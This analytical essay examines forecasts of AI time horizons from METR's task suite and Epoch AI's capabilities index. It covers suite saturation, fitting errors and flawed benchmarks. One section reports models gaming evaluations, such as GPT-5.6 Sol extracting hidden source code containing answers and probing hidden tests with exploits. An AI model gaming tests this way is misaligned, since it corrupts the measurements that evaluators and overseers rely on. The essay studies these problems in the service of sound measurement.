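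Using fewer evaluations also makes a single model's score less certain. If the errors on different evaluations are independent and about equally large, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so going from 25 to 11 makes it about 1.5 times as large. The small shift in Barry's forecasts doesn't measure this added uncertainty, because the two sets of evaluations overlap and so share some of their errors.

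The revised forecast for Mythos Preview is closer to METR's measurement, but Barry made it after METR published its result. Although he applied the same procedure to the new chart and didn't adjust the forecast towards METR's value, the first forecast is still the better test.

### The early and launch versions

Barry argues that METR's result does not show that his forecast was too long, because METR and Anthropic scored different versions of the model. METR tested one from February or March, while the AECI values are for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version with the launch version on some of its cybersecurity tests and found a substantial gap. Barry thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible.

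The difference between the two versions would have to be large to explain the whole error. METR's 80% horizon was 0.6 to 0.8 doublings below his forecasts, which is two and a half to three and a half months of progress at the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling. The two versions were only one or two months apart. Models can improve unusually fast in the last weeks of training, and the cybersecurity results suggest that this one did, so the difference could account for all of the error, but it could also account for only half.

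Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check this without new data. Measuring the launch version on TH1.1 would settle whether 4.6 or 5.5 hours was right for the 80% horizon, but the 50% forecast still could not be checked. Anthropic could also publish an AECI score for the early version, and readers could then use Barry's line to forecast the time horizon of the version METR tested. In early September, METR's chart still had only the early version, and METR listed Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon.

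### Errors by developer

Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated the time horizons of all three Claude models that they scored and METR had already measured. Four models released after the paper allow a fairer test because they could not have influenced the formula. The formula, applied to Epoch AI's September scores, predicts horizons of 3.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.9 for GPT-5.2, 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

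| Forecast or fit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Followers' guesses, February 2026 | +0.6 | −0.6 | – |
| Formula of Ho and colleagues, four later models | +0.7 and +0.9 | +0.2 and −0.4 | – |
| Donahue's line, average by developer | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The first three rows suggest that Claude models have horizons well over one and a half times as long as their general scores imply. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all four Anthropic errors come from just two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If METR's tasks happened to favour those two, every row that includes them would show the same bias.

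Donahue's data show no such difference. A straight line fitted to the 14 models he used reproduces his forecast of 16.4 hours, and deviations from that line average nearly zero for both the six Claude models and the seven OpenAI models. Opus 4.6 is 0.4 doublings above the line, but the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.4 below it. Because the line was fitted to these same models, the averages are weaker evidence than real forecasts. But the underlying index may also measure Claude models more fairly. If Anthropic mostly publishes scores on coding and agentic work, an index of published scores already reflects the skills that METR's tasks test.

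Google's models have tended to fall short of predictions. METR's measurement of Gemini 3 Pro was below Epoch AI's forecast and Donahue's line, and about 18% below the line that the forum user fitted in February. *tdko's shortform* noted that METR gave the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of only 39 minutes, against 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The post described this as worse than expected for such a good model, but added that the model had never done especially well on SWE-bench. Two models are too few for a reliable correction, though both errors fit Ho and colleagues' finding that Gemini models do better on images than on code.

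Adjusting a forecast based on the model's developer is therefore risky. In February the forum user lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 because earlier Claude models had fallen short of the fitted line, but METR's value turned out to be higher. An adjustment based on Epoch AI's December errors would have raised the estimate and brought it closer to METR's value. The size and even the direction of the adjustment depended on which benchmarks and models were in the fit.

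### Benchmarks close to METR's tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so an index of software benchmarks might predict its time horizons better than a general index would. The evidence from single benchmarks is mixed. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons poorly in Ho and colleagues' test, but Donahue, using developers' own scores and newer models, found an R² of 0.86 across 14 models.

Donahue tested such relations by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the relation to the rest, and predicting the omitted model's horizon. The typical error was 40% for SWE-bench Verified and 33% for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It was 9% for his index on the reasoning-era models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, probably the benchmark most like METR's tasks, had an R² of 0.17, but only four models had scores on it.

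Donahue also forecast Mythos Preview's time horizon from each of six benchmarks separately. The forecasts ranged from 5.4 hours for GPQA Diamond to 18.1 for Humanity's Last Exam, with a median of 10.5. Five of the six were below METR's lower bound of 16 hours. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmarks closest to METR's tasks, did no better than the rest, giving 11.3 and 8.7 hours. Because benchmarks saturate, a line fitted to any one of them can only predict horizons up to a limit.

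Combining several software benchmarks into one index could reduce this problem and can change which model is ahead. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the general and software versions of the ECI. The table converts both scores into hours using Ho and colleagues' formula.

| Model | General ECI | Horizon | Software ECI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
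| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 35 hours | 164 | 26 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 26 hours | 167 | 41 hours |

The formula predicts a time horizon for Astra about a third longer than Fable 5.1's when it uses the general scores, but a horizon for Fable 5.1 more than 50% longer than Astra's when it uses the software scores. Measuring both models on the same suite of timed tasks would show which index is the better guide, and the forecasts differ enough that even a fairly noisy measurement would be useful. The predicted hours themselves deserve little trust because they are far beyond the horizons used to derive the formula.

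For Claude Opus 5, which has a general ECI between 161 and 162, the same formula gives a horizon of 16 to 19 hours. If the formula underestimates Opus 5 by as much as it underestimated Opus 4.6, the true horizon would be 30 hours or more.

### Forecasts beyond the longest measured horizon

Donahue's leave-one-out error of 9% is about an eighth of a doubling, far smaller than most of the forecast errors above. It is smaller because most models left out of the fit fall between weaker and stronger models, so the line only has to interpolate. Predicting the time horizon of a new frontier model requires extrapolating past the strongest model in the fit.

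Refitted without Opus 4.6, Donahue's line gives that model a horizon of 8.3 hours, half a doubling below METR's 12.0. The followers' and the forum user's estimates are close to 8.3 hours, so three quite different methods fell short of METR's value by nearly the same amount. All three forecasts lie inside METR's wide interval for the model, so METR's value may have been too high, rather than the forecasts too low.

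Mythos Preview was further out, and the result depended on the curve. Donahue fitted six kinds of curve to all 19 models.

| Curve | R² | Typical error with one model left out | Forecast for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 hours |
| Power law | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 hours |
| S-shaped curve | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 hours |
| Straight line with one bend | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 hours |
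| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 hours |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 hours |

The highest forecast is 3.5 times the lowest, and R² does not help in choosing among the forecasts. The cubic has the highest R², but its forecast of 7.7 hours is less than half of METR's lower bound. The power law has the lowest R² but the smallest error on models left out of the fit, and its forecast is also well below the bound.

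The quadratic fit forecasts a long horizon because of the weakest models. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus all have horizons of 4.0 minutes, although their scores on Donahue's index range from 85 to 112. The quadratic can fit these equal horizons only by curving upwards, which raises its forecast for the strongest models. When Donahue dropped the five oldest models, which his index places before the reasoning era, the quadratic forecast 16.1 hours, almost the same as the straight line.

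Barry's forecast of 40.3 hours is 1.7 doublings beyond the horizon of Opus 4.6, the longest that METR had measured at the time. His R² above 0.99 applies to models below that point and gives no direct evidence about models above it.

Newsroom America reports that METR has since added much longer tasks, which could make it possible to test forecasts of 20 or 40 hours. These tasks would still be an imperfect test of lines fitted to TH1.1. The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 alone moved METR's horizons for GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4 by between 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, which is as large as the error in most of the forecasts. A fair test would refit each line to horizons from the new suite, leaving out the model being forecast, and then compare the line's prediction with that model's measured horizon.

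## What happened when models neared the top of METR's task suite

METR can estimate a model's 50% time horizon well only if its suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. By early 2026, the best models were solving most of the tasks. Their 50% time horizons were about as long as the suite's longest tasks, or longer, so the estimates depended on a handful of results.

### Why a few long tasks decide the result

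An invented suite of 27 tasks shows the mechanism. A model attempts each task once.

| Length of task for a person | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to each of the three possible outcomes gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
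| 0 of 2 | 6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 of 2 | 15 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2 of 2 | 370 hours | 17 hours |

Solving one more task raises the 50% horizon from 15 hours to 370 hours, although no task in the suite is longer than 16 hours. The fitted curve falls steeply only if the model fails long tasks. When it solves both long tasks, its only failures are a one-hour task and a four-hour task, so its success rate barely depends on task length. The curve is then nearly flat and reaches 50% only at a length far beyond the data. If the model solved all 27 tasks, the curve would not fall at all, so there would be no 50% horizon.

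The 80% horizon changes less, because it lies closer to the lengths at which the suite has many tasks.

METR's real suite has 228 tasks, and a model attempts each one several times, so a single result matters less. But the confidence intervals still widen, because some of the random resamples used to compute them leave out the long tasks that the model failed. Those resamples give very long time horizons, which raise the upper end of the interval.

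### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR's first response was to add tasks, especially long ones. When it replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1 in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, 26 of which got a new human completion time. It removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat on them.

The next table shows how this affected seven models. The last two columns show the top of the 95% interval divided by METR's estimate, so a larger number means the horizon could be further above that estimate.

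| Model | Change in 50% horizon | Top of interval ÷ estimate, TH1.0 | Top of interval ÷ estimate, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −35% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −57% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| o3 | +29% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Only the estimate for Opus 4.5, which was near the top of the old suite, became much more precise. The intervals for the other models stayed about as wide as before.

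On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes growth about 26% faster. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the TH1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

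METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of choosing tasks without rigid criteria. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but METR found no consistent pattern across tasks and attributes most of the change between suites to the tasks themselves and to random noise. Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 289 minutes under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect, so the new tasks raised it by about 19%, more than the 11% in the table.

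In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated" and said that measuring stronger models would require still longer tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of the interval was almost seven times the estimate, a larger ratio than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. On 3 March, METR lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes after finding a mistake in its fitting program.

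The program penalised each fit by the square of its slope, which favoured shallow curves. A shallower curve lengthens the estimated time horizon of a strong model and shortens that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks. A curve through that point falls to 50% at 12 hours if its slope is 0.70 and at 14.4 hours if its slope is 0.65. For a weak model that succeeds on 15% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope shortens the horizon from 5.0 minutes to 4.2.

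The mistake therefore exaggerated the distance between the weakest and strongest models. METR corrected it by giving the data 10,000 times as much weight relative to the penalty, so the penalty has no practical effect. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models much less.

METR then tested how other reasonable choices would affect the results. Every row of the table after the first starts from the corrected method.

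| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 12.0 hours |
| Tasks over 8 hours counted as 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | just over 8 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

The corrected value of 12 hours is 2.25 times the lowest one, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the pace since 2024. All of these values lie within METR's corrected interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the alternatives shorten the horizon, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. METR identifies task selection, rather than the choice of method, as the largest source of uncertainty.

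A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench machine learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

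The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) had warned that a model could raise its horizon by getting the RE-Bench tasks right through luck or overfitting. Overfitting does not seem to explain this case. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or better, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests. The improvement is probably real but specific to this kind of work, and it had a large effect on the horizon because the suite has few other long tasks.

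### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April, Lee wrote that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is the limit of what the suite can measure reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours. That result fits a horizon of 20 hours as well as one of 60, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview was on the earlier trend or far above it. By early September, METR had not added another model to the chart.

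Cheating was a further problem, because some models find ways to pass a task without doing it. METR normally counts these attempts as failures. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under this rule and 13 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as successes.

The gap was far larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

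| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace since 2024.

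These results resemble those from the invented suite, where one extra success raised the horizon 25-fold. Counting the cheating attempts as successes removes many of the failures that would make the curve fall. Discarding them leaves several of the informative long tasks with no data, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which avoids both problems but assumes the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. If it could have solved some, the 11.3-hour estimate is too low.

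METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The ECI supports this conclusion, since it places the model level with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says this did not change its conclusions.

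Cheating rates also depend on the prompts in the agent software and the wording of the tasks, so longer tasks alone would not solve the problem.

### What longer tasks cost

METR's suite had few long tasks from the start because good tasks are expensive to make. In a comment on the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that the team had made "the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars". The author added that the time horizon is not a very data-efficient metric, and that the team chose it because it is interpretable.

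Measuring how long people take on tasks requires a lot of skilled labour. On the longer tasks, people often fail more than half the time, so getting four successful times for a task can require eight or more attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, eight attempts take 128 hours for a 16-hour task and 320 hours for a 40-hour task. Timing thirty 40-hour tasks this way would take 9,600 hours, nearly five years of full-time work for one person.

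Testing a model is quicker. METR launches six runs per task, or about a thousand in total, which should take around a day. In practice, it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to check the runs that METR flags for possible cheating. Longer tasks give models more chances to cheat and reviewers more to read.

Without human times, METR has to rely on estimated lengths, as it already does for most of its long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. Including this uncertainty widens the uncertainty intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the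 typical spread between people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, all the horizons rise by the same factor and the trend line keeps its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The ratings for long tasks would then be too short compared with the others, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

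### Using the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon stays within the suite's range longer than the 50% horizon. If the frontier's 80% horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would reach 16 hours in early 2027.

The 80% horizon would probably become unreliable before then, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve. In the invented suite, solving the second 16-hour task raised the 80% horizon from 3.5 hours to 17. The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to the choice of curve. When METR fitted Opus 4.6's results with different reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

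Going further, to a 99% horizon, would replace the shortage of long tasks with a shortage of very short ones. METR says it would need many more of these, and that they are harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since a 1% failure rate is hard to distinguish from errors in the tests.

### METR's measurements at the end of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update of the time horizon on 20 November 2026. Its title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly but "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. In one open-ended task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work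 is needed.

Adding longer tasks extends the scale, but doublings on the new part may not all represent the same gain in difficulty. In October, Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A similar flat stretch among the new long tasks would make progress appear to speed up as models passed through it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks, and METR's November update includes such diagnostics in an appendix.

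METR is also trying a design that avoids timing people on very long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reported a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

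This design measures how much better one model is than another without estimating how long the work would take a person alone. It also replaces pass or fail with a running time, which leaves more room for improvement. But the pilot used only one task, and testing each new model would take participants more days of skilled work. The result is also a ratio between two models, so tracking progress over several years would require a chain of such comparisons.

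Another approach is to evaluate AI systems on work that researchers already give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates still have plenty of room to rise, although METR's suite was already too easy to measure the best models' time horizons reliably. The rates ranged from 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI does not need to write new tasks or pay people to complete them for timing. But it estimates both the human hours and the success rates itself, and outsiders can't run other developers' models on the same tasks. Researchers may also assign harder work as the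 models improve, in which case changes in the success rate would understate the models' progress.

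## What happens to a stitched index when its benchmarks change or saturate

METR could no longer measure the strongest models well once they had solved most of its long tasks. Epoch AI can fix this more easily in the ECI, by adding a harder benchmark without timing people on its tasks. Epoch AI called the index "saturation-proof" in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but that is true only while new hard benchmarks keep arriving and enough models are tested on them.

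### Extending the scale with a harder test

In the earlier invented stitching example, benchmark B has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and Model 3, with a capability of 3, scores 73% on it. Suppose somebody releases a harder benchmark, C, and Model 3 scores 12% on it. Another model scored 88% on B, so its capability is 4, and it scores 27% on C. The logits of the two C scores are −2 and −1, so C has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 5.

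A much stronger model now scores 98% on B and 73% on C. An error of one percentage point on B would put its estimated capability anywhere from 5.5 to 6.6, while the same error on C would keep the estimate within about 0.05 of 6. Adding C has extended the scale without changing the older models' positions.

This works because the two middling models have informative scores on both tests. If only the strongest models took C, their scores of 98% or 99% on B would be a very poor guide to how hard C is. Ho and colleagues name the need for this kind of overlap as the main practical constraint on their method.

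Saturated tests can stay in a stitched index because they still help place weaker models. Epoch AI confirmed in a reply to a reader that it keeps GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande for this reason. But in a basket index, a saturated test takes up weight and shrinks the gaps between the leading models, so the publisher has to replace it.

### What a near-perfect score is worth

A score is informative if a small change in capability would change it by more than the noise. On the logistic curve, a model's expected score *s* rises with capability at the rate *αs*(1 − *s*), where *α* is the benchmark's slope. In the present version of the index, the noise has a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(*s*(1 − *s*)). Dividing the rate by the noise and squaring the result gives, approximately, the information in one score:

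information ≈ *α*² × *s*(1 − *s*) / (4σ_b²)

The product *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score, is 0.25 at 50% and 0.029 at 97%, so a score of 97% carries about a ninth as much information as a score of 50%. The loss is far greater under the older least-squares method because it assumed the same noise at every score.

| Score | Information, present method | Information, least squares |
|---|---|---|
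| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 19% | 4% |
| 97% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 4% | 0.2% |

The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 3% provides as little information about capability as a score of 97%. A frontier model's capability could still be poorly determined after forty tests if it nearly aced thirty and almost completely failed the other ten.

The forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's public code to plot how precisely a score on an individual benchmark determines a model's ECI. That precision depends on the benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise, and on the model's capability.

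The more informative of two tests can become the less informative one as models' ECI rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times as steep. If both are equally noisy, one ARC-AGI score therefore carries about seven times as much information as one WeirdML score for a model with an ECI near 145. For Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5 and expected scores of 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML, the two carry about the same amount. At an ECI of 170, a WeirdML score would carry almost three times as much information as an ARC-AGI score.

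Epoch AI requires four scores between 10% and 90% to compute an ECI, so the strongest models will not have one if too many tests saturate. That is better than publishing an unreliable number, but it would leave gaps in the series where readers most want a value.

### Why new tests look too hard at first

The fit is also unreliable when scores are near zero. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 0% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.21. A difficulty of 160 would imply a score of 11%, so 160 is too low. Difficulties of 180 and 200 would imply scores of 0.2% and 0.003%, which are both indistinguishable from zero on a test with a hundred questions. The scores therefore set a lower limit on the difficulty but hardly any upper limit, and an estimate that averages over the plausible values comes out too high.

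The estimated difficulty also depends on the slope. If the same model scores 2%, the difficulty is 169 with a slope of 0.21 and 199 with a slope of 0.08. Nobody can estimate the slope until some models score above the floor.

When a strong model finally does well on such a test, its score is too high at first and should fall as other models catch up and the estimated difficulty comes down. This happened in the forum user's forecasts of February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and Claude Opus 4.6 lost its lead as a result. In Epoch AI's own revisions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have each lost about 2 points since their early scores and Gemini 3 Pro has lost about 1, but Claude Fable 5 has gained more than a point.

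### The refits in the paper

Ho and colleagues changed their data and assumptions in several ways, refitted the index each time, and re-estimated how fast frontier models improve.

| Refit | Growth in units a year | In ECI points | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55 (0.45–0.67) | 13 | 4.1 months |
| 100 random subsets of benchmarks | median 0.54 (0.43–0.64) | 13 | 4.2 months |
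| Data from before 2023 included | 0.42 | 10 | 5.4 months |

The last column uses the paper's own formula for converting capability into a time horizon. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale, or changing the number of benchmarks a model must have taken, barely affected the results.

Of these tests, the random subsets best indicate what happens when a benchmark is dropped or replaced. The median hardly moves, so no small group of benchmarks produces the trend. But the interval is about as wide as the baseline's, so the choice of benchmarks alone could raise or lower the estimated pace by about a fifth. Because random subsets mix old and new benchmarks in roughly the original proportions, they do not show what would happen if all the benchmarks that separate the strongest models saturated together.

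The fall to 0.42 may reflect slower progress before 2023, which METR's longer doubling time since 2019 also suggests, or the hundred or so early scores may be too few to place the older models properly. A reader of the launch announcement considered the missing years a serious gap and argued that Epoch AI should show that the method can carry a series from one generation of benchmarks to the next. Epoch AI replied that it lacked the data but faced no technical obstacle.

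### How far published scores move

A new edition can change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. The next table compares earlier published values with those of September 2026.

| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI in September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B (an early open chatbot) | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
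| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 | +1.5 |

The earlier values for Vicuna, GPT-4, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from Epoch AI's first edition, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Fable 5's comes from a later edition, from June 2026, when the news site ProPakistani reported that the model had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

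Most scores changed little between the first edition and the September one. About 90 models have a single score in each, and half of those scores changed by 0.7 points or less. Eleven changed by more than 2 points.

The few large changes affect both comparisons between models and estimates of progress. In the first edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails GPT-5 by 7.5 points, which is about six months of progress at 14 points a year. In the September edition, it trails by 3.1 points, or less than three months. Its higher score also raises Anthropic's rate of progress between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10 points a year to 13. The two editions would therefore give different estimates of any later speed-up measured against that period.

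Some of this may come from a change in how Epoch AI organises its data. The first edition scored each reasoning setting separately, and the value in the table is for Sonnet 4.5 with a limited reasoning budget. The September edition has one score per model. But Kimi K2 had only one entry in the first edition, and its score rose even more.

The credible intervals do not account for such revisions. Kimi K2's September interval runs from 137.4 to 142.4 and Sonnet 4.5's from 145.2 to 148.3, and both exclude the earlier values. An interval describes the uncertainty in a model's position given one set of scores and one method, and a new edition changes the scores, the method or both.

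### The effect of the two fixed points

A change in the estimate for either anchor model affects the whole index. Epoch AI has kept both models' scores the same in every edition, and said at launch that it would try to keep them fixed as it added benchmarks.

Suppose new results increase GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20 points to 21 on the old scale and change nothing else. Epoch AI would shrink the scale so that the lead is 20 again, multiplying every model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20/21. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 161.0, and GPT-4 would rise by only 0.2. The frontier's measured growth would slow by about 5%, although its models performed as before. Ratios, such as the pace after 2024 divided by the pace before it, would not change.

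This also affects the width of the intervals. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.4 points, or five and a half months of progress. GPT-5.2 is only 3 points above the anchor, GPT-5, and its interval is 3.4 points wide. Fable 5's interval is an estimate of its distance from GPT-5, between 9.3 and 15.8 points, and any uncertainty about the scale grows with that distance. The rest of the extra width probably comes from the shortage of informative tests at the top, but the published table does not show how much each source contributes.

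The models came out ten months apart, so the interval is consistent with a pace of 11 to 19 points a year, compared with the current trend of 14. Scores from other frontier models narrow the range, but those models took many of the same tests and share some of the same errors.

### SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks can also turn out to contain errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and Epoch AI at first put its error rate at 5–10%, which it judged relatively low. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 27.6% of the problems, a subset that its models often failed to solve. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, have tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, and its page on *SWE-bench Verified* now carries that label.

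If nobody could solve the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 84%, and a model that scored 80% would have solved 95% of the solvable problems. The ECI's formula would convert 80% to a logit of 1.4, but 95% corresponds to a logit of 3.0. On a test with a slope of 0.21, that difference is almost 8 points of capability.

A hidden ceiling can also make a benchmark's slope look shallow. OpenAI notes that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 logits. The ECI frontier rises about 7 points in that time, which gives a slope of 0.05, even shallower than WeirdML's. In the fit, a slope this shallow would imply that the benchmark mixes very easy and very hard problems.

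Epoch AI's correction for a similar ceiling in ExploitGym would not work here, because Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, well above 84%. Some models evidently pass tests that reject other correct solutions. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them reproduce the solution a faulty test accepts.

In February 2026, Epoch AI also upgraded the tools and token limits it gives models on this benchmark, and scores improved significantly. It retested key models and now shows only the new results by default. If an index treated results from before and after the upgrade as one benchmark, newer models would gain points from the upgrade itself. Entering the two versions as separate benchmarks would avoid this if enough models had taken both.

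Epoch AI gives no rule for flawed benchmarks in its FAQ or method description, and does not say in either whether SWE-bench Verified remains in the general index. The Bayesian fit gives noisy benchmarks less weight, which helps if errors scatter scores at random but not if they favour one developer's models. Removing SWE-bench Verified would probably lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's index score slightly, since it did better there than predicted, and raise that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did worse. The results from random subsets suggest that the overall trend would change little.

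### FrontierMath

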